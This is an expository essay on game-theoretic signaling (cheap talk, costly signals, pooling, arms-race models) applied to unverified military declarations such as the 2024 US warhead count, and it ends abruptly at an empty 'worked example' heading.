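# Cheap talk and costly signals in unverified military declarations

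## What an unverified declaration is and how signaling theory reads it

Governments sometimes tell their rivals how many weapons or soldiers they have without giving anyone a way to check. The United States did this in July 2024, when the U.S. Department of Energy's *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2024) put the country's nuclear stockpile at 3,748 warheads as of September 2023, down from a peak of 31,255 in 1967. The document lists a total for every year back to 1962, but it doesn't give the warheads' locations or the units that hold them. The count includes both active warheads and inactive ones, which are kept in depots without their tritium bottles. It excludes retired warheads, of which approximately 2,000 were awaiting dismantlement. For non-strategic weapons (the shorter-range, battlefield kind), the document reports only a decline of more than 90 percent since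 1991, without giving the starting number.

A statement like this is a self-declaration, a state's own account to other states of what it holds or is doing. It is an aggregate declaration because it gives only totals, without locations, units or serial numbers. It is unverified because other states cannot check the figure through inspections or agreed monitoring. Arms control treaties have let Russian inspectors look at some American warheads and missiles, but no treaty has let another country count the whole stockpile.

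Outsiders have other ways to learn about what an unverified declaration describes. Rivals have satellites and spies, and independent analysts make their own counts. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *United States Discloses Nuclear Warhead Numbers; Restores Nuclear Transparency*, the group's estimate before the United States disclosed its warhead count was 3,708, only 40 away from the official number.

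### Informing and reassuring

A published total might inform a rival, by changing its estimate of what the state holds, or reassure it, by changing its estimate of what the state intends. Reassurance here means convincing the rival that the state will not exploit the rival's restraint.

Suppose a country thinks its neighbor has about 300 missile launchers, give or take a hundred. The neighbor announces 380, and the country believes it. The country's estimate rises by 80 and becomes much more precise. But the number doesn't show whether the launchers are for defense or for a surprise attack, and the country may well feel less safe. Now suppose instead that satellites had already found all 380. The announcement doesn't change the estimate, but if a neighbor planning an attack would probably have kept quiet, the announcement is a small piece of evidence that this neighbor isn't planning one.

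The American figure is close to a pure case of informing. An analyst who accepted it would raise the Federation's estimate by about one percent, which would probably not change anyone's view of what the United States intends to do with its warheads. The government's stated reasons for the release, however, have more to do with what kind of state the United States is. The U.S. Department of Energy presents the release as a contribution to nonproliferation and disarmament. *The U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile*, a web page of NNSA, the agency that maintains the warheads, describes the agency's transparency as unique among nuclear-armed states. The total could be accurate without supporting these claims.

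A state's motive for publishing also affects which way it would be tempted to lie. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, separates two situations. In reassurance, a state tries to show that its goals are compatible with its rival's, so it will often have reason to understate its arsenal. In coercive bargaining, a state tries to look more willing to fight than its rival supposes in order to extract concessions, so it will often have reason to overstate its arsenal. Anyone reading a published total has to guess which situation applies, and Yoder points out that both can occur at once between the same two countries.

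### Types and messages

Game theorists model the situation with two players, a sender and a receiver. The sender knows something about itself, called its type, that the receiver cannot see. The sender chooses a message, and the receiver revises its beliefs about the sender's type in response. The receiver then takes an action that affects both players, such as building more missiles or holding off.

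A type can be a quantity, like the 380 launchers, or a motive. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could persuade rivals that it would not use a lead in powerful AI to threaten their survival. In their analysis, the relevant type is how much the United States would want to exploit such a lead.

What the receiver learns from a message depends on which types of sender would have sent it. Suppose the receiver thinks its rival is equally likely to be restrained or aggressive, and the rival then publishes a low total. If both types would have published that total, the receiver learns nothing and the odds stay even. This is called pooling, because all types send the same message. The receiver can be certain that its rival is restrained if an aggressive one would have published something else. This is called separating, because different types send different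 messages.

Much of real life falls between the two. Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, a set of lecture notes on signaling in crises, works out the intermediate case with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief on new evidence. Let *p* be the receiver's initial belief that the sender is the honest type, and suppose that the honest type always sends the message. Let *β* be the chance that the dishonest type copies it. After the message, the receiver's belief is

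*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*β*).

If *p* and *β* are both one half, the message raises the receiver's belief from one half to two thirds.

Cheap talk is a costless, nonbinding message that the receiver cannot check. In the crises that Slantchev describes, one state challenges another and wants to be thought tough. If the defender believed every claim of toughness, weak challengers would make the claim too, and the defender would have to stop believing it.

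This eventually leads to a babbling equilibrium. An equilibrium is a situation in which no player could do better by changing only its own behavior. In a babbling equilibrium, the receiver ignores the messages because they carry no information, and the sender has no reason to make them informative because the receiver would ignore them anyway. Every game of pure cheap talk has an equilibrium like this, but theorists argue about whether a given game has any others.

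An unverified declaration is not necessarily cheap talk. A state can easily publish a figure such as 3,748 warheads, and no foreign inspector can count them. But a rival's intelligence service might find evidence against the figure, and the state might then face consequences for the lie.

### The stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma

Whether a rival has any use for reassurance depends on what it would do once reassured. Two simple games show the possibilities. A 1978 article by the political scientist Robert Jervis made both standard tools for thinking about arms races. In each game, two states decide at the same time whether to restrain themselves or arm. The first number in each cell is State A's payoff and the second is State B's. The numbers are illustrative, and only their ranking matters.

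The stag hunt is named after a parable by Rousseau in which hunters can catch a stag if they all stay at their posts, but any of them may leave to chase a hare.

| Stag hunt | B restrains | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A arms** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Each state does best when both hold back. But a state that holds back alone gets nothing, so it will arm if it expects the other to arm. If A thinks B will hold back with probability *q*, A's expected payoff is 4*q* from holding back and 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*) from arming, so A does better by holding back when *q* is above two thirds. Acharya and Ramsay (2013) give the general version in *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma*. If the payoff from holding back alone is zero, *w* is the payoff when both arm, and *b* is what a state gives up by arming against a rival that holds back, then *q* must be above *w* / (*w* + *b*).

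The prisoner's dilemma changes one payoff for each state. Arming against a restrained rival now yields 5 instead of 3.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B restrains | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| **A arms** | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

Now each state does better by arming whatever the other does, even though both would prefer mutual restraint to the resulting arms race. A has no reason to hold back, however much it trusts B, at least if they play only once.

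States often do not know whether they are in a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma, and scholars trace this uncertainty to different sources. Yoder traces it to motives. A state cannot tell whether its rival has stag hunt or prisoner's dilemma preferences, and the rival reassures it by persuading it that they are stag hunt preferences. Acharya and Ramsay, following Jervis, look at military technology. If attacking is easier than defending, both states are in a prisoner's dilemma, however decent their motives, and if defending is easier, they are in a stag hunt. A declaration of peaceful intentions addresses doubt about motives, but it does little to reassure a rival that fears whoever strikes first will win.

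### What makes a signal costly

The usual remedy for cheap talk is a costly signal, an act or statement whose cost makes it less attractive to a bluffing state. Yoder stresses that the signal must be costly for a bluffer but need not be for an honest sender.

Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways for leaders to make a signal costly. They can sink costs, by doing something expensive up front, or tie their hands, by ensuring that they will suffer later if they go back on their word. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, observed that this distinction involves both when the state incurs the cost and whether the cost depends on what the state does afterwards. Combining these two properties gives four kinds of cost, two of which had no name.

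| | Same cost whatever the state does later | Cost depends on what the state does later |
|---|---|---|
| **State pays now** | Sunk cost | Reducible cost |
| **State pays later** | Installment cost | Tying hands |

Mobilizing troops is the standard example of a sunk cost, and Slantchev gives a numerical illustration. A challenger gains 10 if the defender gives way and 0 if it makes no challenge. If the defender resisted, a tough challenger would fight and a weak one would back down. Suppose mobilization costs the tough challenger 5 and the weak one 11. The weak challenger would net −1 even if its bluff succeeded, so it doesn't mobilize. The tough one does, which lets the defender tell them apart. The defender then gives way without a war, and the tough challenger nets 5.

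If mobilizing costs the weak challenger only 7, a successful bluff gains it 3, so mobilizing no longer fully separates weak challengers from strong ones. Still, in the equilibrium where weak challengers sometimes bluff, the defender resists 15 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent when mobilization is free, and the risk of war falls in proportion.

Tying hands usually means making a public commitment. A leader who publicly vows not to back down will look foolish or lose office for backing down, but loses nothing if nobody tests the vow. In Slantchev's example, a weak challenger facing a weak defender prefers capitulating, with a payoff of −10, to fighting, with a payoff of −12. A public promise lowers the payoff from capitulating to −16, so the challenger now prefers to fight. The promise therefore changes what the challenger will do rather than only revealing what it already intended.

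Installment costs are costs that a state keeps paying over time. The United States keeps nuclear weapons at bases in allied countries, partly to show that it would defend those allies. Building the storage sites was a sunk cost, but guarding and maintaining the weapons is an installment cost. Quek estimates the upkeep of one NATO base with twenty warheads at about $260 million a year.

A reducible cost is one that a state incurs in advance and partly recovers if it carries out its threat. Bomb shelters, for example, are expensive and of little use to a government that has no intention of fighting, but they make a war less terrible if one comes. On the day he announced the blockade of Cuba in October 1962, President Kennedy also announced the evacuation of military families from the American base at Guantánamo. Quek, who later tested all four mechanisms on survey respondents, counts the evacuation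 as a reducible cost.

Most real signals mix several of these, as the nuclear bases do. Nearly all the examples are threats. The same logic applies to reassurance, but Yoder argues that it is harder to put into practice, because the obvious ways of showing goodwill, such as scrapping half its missiles, leave even an honest state more exposed if it has misjudged its rival.

Of the four kinds of cost, a bare statement can most easily carry tying hands. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, includes unilateral statements of AI policy and votes in international bodies in this category. For a declared total, the equivalent is the lying cost, which is what a state expects to lose by making a false statement, including the penalty if somebody exposes it. The declaration is cheap talk if the lying cost is close to zero and a costly signal if it is large, even without inspections.

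### Signals and indices

In 1970, before the terms "cheap talk" and "costly signals" became common, Jervis made a related distinction between signals and indices. A signal is something a state says or does to project an image, and honest and dishonest states alike can issue one "on the cheap." An index is evidence about how a state will behave that is either too costly to fake or too inherent to the state to be faked. *Robert Jervis*, Snyder's 2000 profile, treats signals and indices as the forerunners of cheap talk and costly signals.

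The match is not exact, because an index can be easy to produce for a state that has the quality it shows, as long as other states cannot imitate it. Slantchev cites Israeli aircraft hitting Egypt's Aswan Dam with paint bombs during the 1973 war, which only an air force able to reach the dam could have done. He adds that states rarely do such things, since showing an opponent a capability without using it gives the opponent time to counter it.

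A single published total is very far from being an index, because a state with 2,000 warheads can publish "3,748" as easily as a state with 3,748 can. A series of yearly figures is perhaps a little harder to invent, since each figure has to agree with earlier releases. Aggregate declarations leave out the details that would really help a rival test the number, such as locations and serial numbers, though the locations at least would also help it plan an attack.

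### The positions in dispute

There are four main views of what an unverified declaration can do. The most skeptical is that a declared total nobody can check gives rivals no information, because a state with something to hide would publish the same reassuring figure as a state with nothing to hide. A more hopeful view, which fits the stag hunt, is that cheap talk can inform, and sometimes calm, the two sides when their interests overlap enough. Others hold that lying is usually risky, since rivals have their own intelligence and a state caught in a falsehood loses some credibility. And some think that even truthful disclosure can make a rivalry more dangerous by revealing a weakness or alerting an opponent to a strength.

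## The case that a declaration nobody can check says nothing

The skeptical view grew out of work on why wars happen. War destroys things that both sides would rather keep, so two governments that knew how a war would go should be able to agree on a similar outcome without fighting. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) asked what stops them. Part of the answer was that each government has private information about its strength and its willingness to fight, and has reasons to misstate both. Exchanging this information honestly would show them which bargains they both prefer to war, but each government also wants better terms for itself.

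In a simple version of Fearon's model, with illustrative numbers, two states dispute a territory worth 100. State A demands a share, and State B either gives it up or fights. Each side has an even chance of winning a war, and the winner takes everything. War would cost A 10 and B either 10 or 40, and only B knows its own cost. A resolute B, with the low cost, expects to net 40 from a war, so it will give up to 60 to avoid one. A reluctant B, with the high cost, expects to net only 10, so it will give up to 90.

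Suppose A thinks the two types are equally likely. If it demands 60, it gets 60 for certain. If it demands 90, it gets 90 half the time and a war worth 40 the other half, for an average of 65. So A demands 90, even though this brings an even chance of war.

If B can make an announcement first, a resolute B would like to say that it will fight over any demand above 60. But if A believed this and asked for only 60, a reluctant B would say the same thing, because it would then keep 40 instead of 10. A therefore ignores the announcement and still demands 90. Fearon proves more generally that if A has a single best demand when nobody talks, and doesn't choose its demand at random, it makes the same demand whatever B announces, and the overall risk of war doesn't change.

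The proof is consistent with small changes in A's beliefs. In the example, A prefers demanding 90 as long as it thinks the chance that B is resolute is below 60 percent, so an announcement could raise A's estimate from 50 to 55 percent without changing the demand. Fearon also allows that talk may matter in some other kinds of bargaining, and between states that deal with each other often enough to build reputations.

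Honest governments also struggle to be believed when nobody can check their declarations. On July 21, 1914, Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian threats or military measures against Serbia. This was true, but German leaders had already decided to discount such warnings. Three days earlier, Germany's foreign secretary had written that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg."

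### Overstating and understating

A government may overstate its strength to win concessions, understate it to seem harmless, or hide it so that a rival can't prepare for it.

Japan had reason to hide its strength before its war with Russia in 1904. Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly win, and most European observers agreed. Japan's chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked immediately. The Japanese had better intelligence than the Russians, and they knew how much a decade of reform and training had improved their army. If Russia had known this, it might have offered the compromise over Korea and Manchuria that Japan wanted. But Fearon points out that Japan could not just announce that its army was good, since the Russians would have had no reason to believe it. Explaining how it planned to win would have been more persuasive, but would have made the plan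 less likely to work.

Slantchev (2010) models this dilemma in *Feigning Weakness*. A strong state wants its opponent to think it strong during bargaining, but weak if bargaining fails and they fight. In the model, a challenger makes a demand and a defender accepts or rejects it. A defender that rejects the demand then decides whether to pay for extra mobilization before the war starts.

Suppose a strong challenger wins 80 percent of the time against an unmobilized defender and 50 percent of the time against a mobilized one. For a weak challenger, the figures are 40 and 30 percent. If mobilizing is as bad for the defender as a 20-point drop in its chance of winning, it is worthwhile only when the defender thinks the challenger is at least 50 percent likely to be strong. A strong challenger that keeps the defender's estimate below that level raises its chance of winning by 30 points. Slantchev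 finds equilibria in which strong states sometimes make the same modest demand a weak state would make. They accept a worse deal if the defender gives in so that they can catch it unprepared if it refuses.

China's entry into the Korean War prompted the model. In the fall of 1950, the Chinese government warned against an American advance through North Korea but made no obvious preparations for war. In late November, the American command in the region estimated that no more than about 70,000 Chinese "volunteers" were in the country, facing over 440,000 United Nations troops. The actual number of Chinese troops was more than 300,000. They had hidden by day, and officers could shoot any man who moved while an aircraft was overhead. Slantchev argues that China would have preferred to deter the advance but was unwilling to give up surprise in case deterrence failed, though some historians think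 China wanted the fight.

A rival that knew which way a government was lying could correct for it. If the government always reported three quarters of its missile launchers, a declaration of 300 would mean 400. If it always inflated the number by half, 300 would mean 200. But a rival that doesn't know whether the government is trying to frighten it or lull it can't choose between the two corrections. Even a known bias may not last, because a government that realizes its rival is scaling the figure up has a reason to report even fewer launchers.

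This makes a declared figure unreliable, but it can still carry some information. Skeptics need the pooling argument to show that it carries none.

### The pooling argument

Baliga and Sjöström (2004) describe the argument in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, although they think its conclusion sometimes fails when truly aggressive governments are rare. Two governments are deciding whether to acquire new weapons. Whatever a government plans to do itself, it is better off if its rival doesn't acquire them. Every type of government should therefore send the message most likely to make the rival hold back. Because all types send the same message, which is called pooling, the rival can't learn from it which type it faces.

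Which message works best depends on the rival. A nervous rival may hold back if it hears a low number, and an opportunistic one if it hears a high number. In either case, if declaring 500 warheads makes the rival hold back, a state with 500 and a state with 900 will both declare 500.

By Bayes' rule, a denial of secret arming carries no information only if every rival that is arming issues it, as every honest rival does. Suppose a government thinks there is a 30 percent chance that its rival is secretly arming, and the rival denies it. Of 100 such rivals, 30 would be arming and 70 would not. If all 100 deny it, 30 of the denials are false, so the government should still put the chance at 30 percent.

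Now suppose that only 60 percent of the arming states deny it, while all the states that are not arming also deny it. Then 18 of the 88 denials are false, so the chance that a rival is arming after it denies it is 18/88, or about 20 percent. The results for other shares are as follows.

| Share of arming states that deny it | Chance that a state is arming, given its denial |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
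| 30% | 11% |
| 60% | 20% |
| 90% | 28% |
| 100% | 30% |

A denial is therefore informative whenever some arming states would not make it. Skeptics reply that this can't last. In the 60 percent case, 12 of the 30 arming states don't issue a denial, so their rivals can be certain that they are arming. Any of the 12 could lower that probability to about 20 percent by denying it. If they lose nothing by denying it, all 12 will eventually do so, and the probability that a state is arming, given that it has denied it, will return to 30 percent.

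The conclusion that an unverified declaration is worthless assumes that a state loses nothing by making a false one, because only a loss from lying could keep some of the states that are arming from making the declaration too.

### Promises in a stag hunt

The game theorist Robert Aumann argued in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990) that a promise to cooperate proves nothing even in a stag hunt, where both sides do best if both hold back. Talk seems most likely to work in such a game. Fearon doubted the value of talk in bargaining, but he thought two states in a stag hunt could easily solve their problem by communicating.

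*Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness, 2000) gives the payoffs of Aumann's game, shown below with the two moves relabeled as restraining and arming.

| Aumann's game | B restrains | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| **A arms** | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

Suppose the two states agree to hold back. If A plans to keep the agreement, it gets 9 if B holds back and 0 if B arms. If A plans to break it, it gets 8 if B holds back and 7 if B arms. In both cases A wants B to believe its promise, so it would make the same promise whatever it planned to do. Aumann concluded that the agreement "conveys no information about what the players will do."

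A state can break its promise in this game without being greedy. It prefers the 9 from mutual restraint to the 8 from cheating, but with these payoffs restraint is worthwhile only if it is more than seven-eighths sure that the other state will hold back.

This standard is demanding because a declaration can be informative without reassuring a government enough to change its decision. A government that thinks there is a 30 percent chance that its rival is arming will arm as well, and will still arm if a denial lowers the chance to 20 percent. With these payoffs, a denial would change the government's decision only if fewer than a third of arming states were willing to lie.

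Aumann's argument depends on a player who plans to defect still wanting the other to cooperate. A state that is arming would normally prefer its rival to be unarmed, so it has a reason to mislead. In Rousseau's parable, a hunter who has decided to chase a hare may not care whether the others stay at their posts, in which case he has no reason to mislead them.

The economist Joseph Farrell, whose reply Charness quotes, thought it mattered whether the speaker decides before or after it speaks. An undecided state may have a reason to keep its promise, because restraint is its best choice if it expects the other state to believe it. A state that has already decided to arm has only the motive to mislead. Farrell found Aumann's criticism compelling when the decision comes first, but was unsure about it when the declaration comes first. Charness reports laboratory evidence against Aumann, while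 *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* reports laboratory evidence for him.

Farrell's distinction weakens the case for believing declared totals. A promise not to build missiles may influence a state that has not yet decided whether to build them, but publishing a count of existing missiles cannot change decisions the state made years ago.

Acharya and Ramsay find that talk can fail even when both states want only security and are almost certain of each other's motives. In their model, each state gets a slightly inaccurate reading of whether military technology favors attack or defense. A state whose reading clearly favors attack will arm. A state whose reading is slightly better for defense also arms, because it knows its rival may have received a worse one. A state with a still better reading arms because its rival may be in that second position, and so on. Both states therefore arm,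 however favorable their readings.

Letting the two states talk often doesn't help. If only one can speak, and it chooses from a finite list of messages, talking doesn't change the outcome. If both can speak and each has two possible messages, there are conditions under which they still never cooperate. Acharya and Ramsay have no theorem about talk that covers all the games they study, and their main result requires that arming not be too risky. Even so, their work suggests that a state can be quite sure its rival is decent and still have no use for its assurances.

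### Why states might prefer secrecy

Fearon's argument starts with states that already have private information. Meirowitz and Sartori (2008), in *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War*, argue that states create it on purpose. In their models, two states start with no secrets from each other, invest in military capacity and then bargain. Each has an incentive to keep the other uncertain about its exact capacity, even though this creates a risk of war. This would explain why governments spend so much on military secrecy and why they often disagree about which of them is stronger.

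If Meirowitz and Sartori are right, a state that publishes an exact and believable total usually gives up something valuable. A skeptic would therefore expect most published totals to be vague, false or already known to rivals. Outside analysts had already estimated the American warhead count closely, so it was at least partly known before it was published.

In *Military Strategy, Private Information, and War*, Lindsey (2015) observes that soldiers and leaders have found many ways to reveal their capabilities credibly at little cost. In 1887, during difficult negotiations with Russia, Bismarck showed the Russian ambassador a copy of Germany's secret treaty with Austria. A government that publishes only a total may have had better evidence and decided not to show it.

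Lindsey argues that both strong and weak states may conceal information even when they could reveal it credibly at no cost. A government's refusal to provide proof is therefore also hard to interpret, and does not necessarily mean that it is hiding a weakness.

Fearon gives a reason to doubt that hidden military strength often matters. If it did, leaders would become less confident of victory when an opponent refused to back down, because the refusal would suggest that the opponent was stronger than they had thought. Fearon knew of no clear instance of this in any international crisis. Leaders do, however, very often revise their views of an opponent's willingness to fight. So even if a rival believed a declared total, it might not learn what it most wanted to know, which is how willing the other side is to fight.

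### Gestures that an exploitative state would not copy

Most people who doubt states' words still think that states can reassure each other through actions. The political scientist Andrew Kydd developed a formal theory of how they do so. According to Baliga and Sjöström, his 1997 article distinguished "greedy" states that want war from "security seekers" that want peace, and discussed how a state's early decisions about arming can show which kind it is. He extended the theory in a 2005 book, *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations*. Acharya and Ramsay write that he showed there that trustworthy states can often separate themselves from untrustworthy ones, and that costly gestures can reduce even very high distrust to a manageable level.

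A gesture separates the two types only if an exploitative state would refuse to make it even if the gesture were certain to win the rival's trust. The costlier mobilization in Slantchev's example met the equivalent condition for threats. For reassurance, let *g* be what a state gains when its rival chooses not to arm, and let *c* be what it loses by making the gesture. The gesture separates the types if *c* is greater than *g* for an exploitative state and less than *g* for a restrained one.

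A gesture that only a restrained state would make is hard to find, because an exploitative state often gains more from being trusted. Suppose a restrained state gets a payoff of 4 when both sides hold back and 2 when both arm, so its rival's trust is worth 2. An exploitative state also gets 2 when both arm, but it gets 5 by arming against a rival that holds back, so its rival's trust is worth 3. If a gesture reduces either type's payoff by 2.5, the exploitative state will make it and the restrained state won't. To distinguish the two, a gesture has to reduce the exploitative state's payoff by more than 3 and the restrained state's by less than 2.

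Wasting money is therefore a poor way to reassure a rival. Giving up weapons mainly useful for attack is more promising, because a state planning an attack loses much more by doing so than one that only wants to defend itself.

Mikhail Gorbachev's troop cuts come close to meeting this condition. He announced at the United Nations on December 7, 1988, that the Soviet Union would reduce its armed forces by 500,000 troops within two years, without asking the West for anything in return. It would also withdraw six tank divisions from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary and disband them. A government planning to invade Western Europe would have badly needed those divisions and would have had little use for Western goodwill without them. A government that mainly wanted to defend its own territory could spare them more easily. The cuts still had a drawback, since Soviet troops also helped keep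 the region's communist governments in power.

A Soviet leader who meant to keep the tanks could have given the same speech. Skeptics argue that the reassurance came later, when Western governments could watch the divisions leave.

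## The case that free talk can inform when interests overlap

When different types of state want different things from a rival, some of them may have a reason to say something different from the others. The West would have learned nothing from Gorbachev's speech if every possible Soviet leader had wanted the same Western reaction to it, which is the skeptics' pooling argument.

In the lecture notes *Cheap Talk*, Sobel (2007) gives two conditions for cheap talk to be informative. Senders with different private information must want different responses from the receiver, and there must be some response that both sides would like less than the one the receiver would choose if it knew the truth. Military rivals can often meet the second condition, since both would rather avoid a war that neither wanted, although Sobel remarks that, taken naively, it rules out communication with enemies.

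### What a rival can learn from a declared total

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) gives the standard model of talk between parties who agree only in part. To apply it to a declared total, suppose a state's true number of missile launchers, *t*, is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, where 1 stands for the largest arsenal it might plausibly have. The rival acts as if the total were *a*, and wants *a* to equal *t*. The declaring state wants *a* to be higher than *t* by a fixed amount, *b*. The rival loses (*a* − *t*)² and the declaring state loses (*a* − *t* − *b*)².

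The declaring state therefore wants to exaggerate, but only up to a point. It might want to look strong enough to deter an attack without looking so strong that its neighbor starts building up its own forces.

Let the largest plausible arsenal be 1,000 launchers and let *b* be 0.05, or 50 launchers. If the rival believed exact figures, a state with 400 launchers would declare 450. If the rival corrected for this, the state would exaggerate more.

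Ranges can stay believable if they are wide enough. Suppose a state can say only that it has fewer than 133 launchers, between 133 and 467, or more than 467. The rival responds to the middle of whichever range it hears, which is 67, 300 or 733. A state with 400 launchers would like the rival to respond as if it had 450. It tells the truth because the response is then only 150 too low, whereas claiming the top range would make it 283 too high.

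Each cut must fall where a state is indifferent between the two neighboring statements. A state with 133 launchers would like the rival to act as if it had 183, halfway between 67 and 300. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, from a course at MIT, derives the general rule that, in this case, each range must be 4*b* wider than the one below it. When *b* is 0.05, the difference is 0.2, so the three widths are 0.133, 0.333 and 0.533. Four ranges would not fit, because the extra widths alone would add up to 1.2, more than the total width of 1.

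| *b* | Most ranges possible | Where the cuts fall |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.023, 0.086, 0.189, 0.331, 0.514, 0.737 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.133, 0.467 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.300 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.100 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | none |

Once *b* reaches a quarter of the scale, the upper of two ranges would have to be wider than the lower one by the whole scale, so only one range is possible and the declaration conveys nothing. Crawford and Sobel prove that, under fairly general assumptions, every equilibrium divides the scale into ranges like this. Their theorem holds, although Kono and Kandori (2021) corrected some statements in the proof in a *Corrigendum*.

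A declaration that uses three ranges cuts the rival's typical error from 289 launchers to 126. The declaring state gains too, because it also suffers when the rival's response is far off. Wolitzky notes that with these payoffs, both sides prefer whichever equilibrium conveys more information.

In the model, a state that declares exactly 612 launchers conveys no more than one that says it has "more than 467," so a state that rounds its figures may be conveying as much as it could with exact ones. Vagueness isn't good evidence of concealment, since a rival may not have believed anything more precise than a rough range. The American statement that non-strategic warheads have fallen by more than 90 percent is at least the kind of claim that could be credible in this model.

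The ranges also widen in the direction the state would like to exaggerate. A state that wants to look strong can be fairly precise about a small arsenal but only vague about a large one. The reverse is true for a state that wants to look weak. The rival still has to know whether the state wants to look strong or weak, and the skeptics doubt that the rival usually knows.

There is no obvious way to measure *b* for a real government. Some governments may not have a *b*, because they always want to look as strong as possible. According to Wolitzky, talk can fail completely when the sender always wants the same response.

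Even a sender like this may be able to say something credible if there are two things to talk about. In an example that Wolitzky takes from the economists Chakraborty and Harbaugh, a seller has two goods and a buyer will buy one at most. The seller can't credibly say that both are excellent, but it can say which is better, because it doesn't care which one it sells. This raises the chance of a sale from one half to two thirds. Trager's *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy* (2024) develops a related model for talks between states. By the same reasoning, a government that wanted to look strong but didn't care whether on land or at sea could credibly say which of its forces was stronger.

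The result may be fragile. Wolitzky suspects that if the seller slightly preferred to sell one of the goods, its message would reflect that preference instead of the truth. Governments presumably do care which of their forces a rival worries about.

### How fear spreads between peaceful states

In Crawford and Sobel's model, one side talks and the other acts. In an arms race, both sides can talk and both can arm, so talk can also help two states that would each hold back if they were sure the other would. Baliga and Sjöström's is the leading model of this. They set out the pooling argument in order to show how states can avoid pooling.

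Two states decide at the same time whether to arm. State A's payoffs are below, and B's have the same form.

| A's payoff | B arms | B restrains |
|---|---|---|
| **A arms** | −*c* | *µ* − *c* |
| **A restrains** | −*d* | 0 |

The cost of arming is *c*, the harm from holding back while the rival arms is *d*, and the gain from being the only one to arm is *µ*. Each state knows its own *c*, which is its type, but not its rival's. The cost includes more than money, so a leader who enjoys the prestige of new weapons has a low *c*, and one who would rather spend on relieving poverty has a high one.

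Baliga and Sjöström assume that *d* is larger than any possible *c*, so every state arms if it is sure its rival will. A state with *c* above *µ* prefers mutual restraint, as in the stag hunt, while one with *c* below *µ* arms whatever its rival does.

Suppose that costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, that *d* is 1.2 and that *µ* is 0.001. These numbers are illustrative and don't come from the article. Only one state in a thousand has a cost below 0.001 and will arm regardless. But a state that sees a probability *p* of its rival arming will arm too if its own cost is below

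*pd* + (1 − *p*)*µ*.

With *p* at 0.001, this comes to about 0.0022. States with costs between 0.001 and 0.0022 don't want to exploit anyone, but they arm because they might meet the one state in a thousand that does. Now 2.2 states in a thousand are arming, which raises the threshold to 0.0036, and so on. Fewer than 3 percent of states are arming after ten rounds, about 18 percent after twenty, and all of them by the thirtieth.

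These rounds are steps of reasoning that both governments can go through before either builds anything. The only equilibrium is an arms race, even though 999 states in a thousand would prefer that neither side armed.

Whether the fear spreads to everyone depends on how common the different costs are. Let *F*(*c*) be the share of states with a cost of *c* or less. The race is certain, however small *µ* is, if

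*F*(*c*)*d* ≥ *c* for every possible *c*.

Consider a state with cost *c* that expects every state with a lower cost to arm. If it holds back, its expected loss is *F*(*c*)*d*. If it arms, it bears the cost *c*. Baliga and Sjöström's multiplier condition requires the expected loss to be at least as large as the cost for every state. When the condition holds, the small extra temptation of *µ* makes each state prefer to arm, so the fear spreads to all of them. In the example, *F*(*c*) equals *c* and *d* is 1.2, so the condition holds because 1.2*c* is never less than *c*.

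It fails if states with low costs are rare enough. Suppose instead that *F*(*c*) is *c*², so that only one state in a hundred has a cost below 0.1, rather than one in ten. Then the fear dies out almost immediately, and in one equilibrium only about one state in a million arms. Everyone arming is still an equilibrium, but no longer the only one.

Jervis attributed arms spirals partly to leaders' failure to understand them. In this model, leaders arm because they understand the spiral perfectly. But the distrust has to be mutual. Baliga and Sjöström show that if everyone knew one state's cost of arming, the fear could not develop in the same way.

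### Why honest hawks do not solve the problem

Both states now send a message before they decide. They simultaneously say "Hawk" or "Dove," and each remains free to do as it likes afterwards.

Talk does not prevent arming if states with low costs of arming say Hawk and the rest say Dove. A state that says Hawk reveals that it is likely to arm, so its rival will be inclined to arm in self-defense. A state that is going to arm anyway would much rather face an unarmed rival, so it has a reason to say Dove. It will say Hawk only if the rival is then at least as likely to hold back as it would be after hearing Dove. Baliga and Sjöström prove that states can divide themselves in this way only if both will arm whatever they have said, because the aggressive states then gain nothing by lying.

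The equilibrium that works divides states into three groups by their cost of arming. The "very tough" states, with the lowest costs, and the "normal" states, with the highest, say Dove. The "fairly tough" states in between say Hawk. If both states say Hawk, neither arms. If only one says Hawk, both arm. If both say Dove, the very tough states arm and the normal ones don't.

| | Very tough (says Dove) | Fairly tough (says Hawk) | Normal (says Dove) |
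|---|---|---|---|
| **Very tough** | Both arm | Both arm | Only the very tough state arms |
| **Fairly tough** | Both arm | Both restrain | Both arm |
| **Normal** | Only the very tough state arms | Both arm | Both restrain |

When both states say Hawk, the result is peace, because the states that would arm no matter what pretend to be doves and never say Hawk. Two states that say it have each shown that they are willing to hold back if the other does.

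The fairly tough states say Hawk because they want to know what their rival will do. A state that says Hawk can be certain, since its rival will hold back if that rival also said Hawk and arm if it said Dove. A state that says Dove faces a rival that is more likely to hold back but harder to predict. Normal states accept that uncertainty because arming is expensive for them. Very tough states don't mind it because they will arm anyway.

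This is how the model gets around Aumann's objection that every state wants its rival to hold back, whatever it plans to do itself. States in all three groups still want this, but they differ in how much they would give up to avoid guessing wrong.

### A worked example

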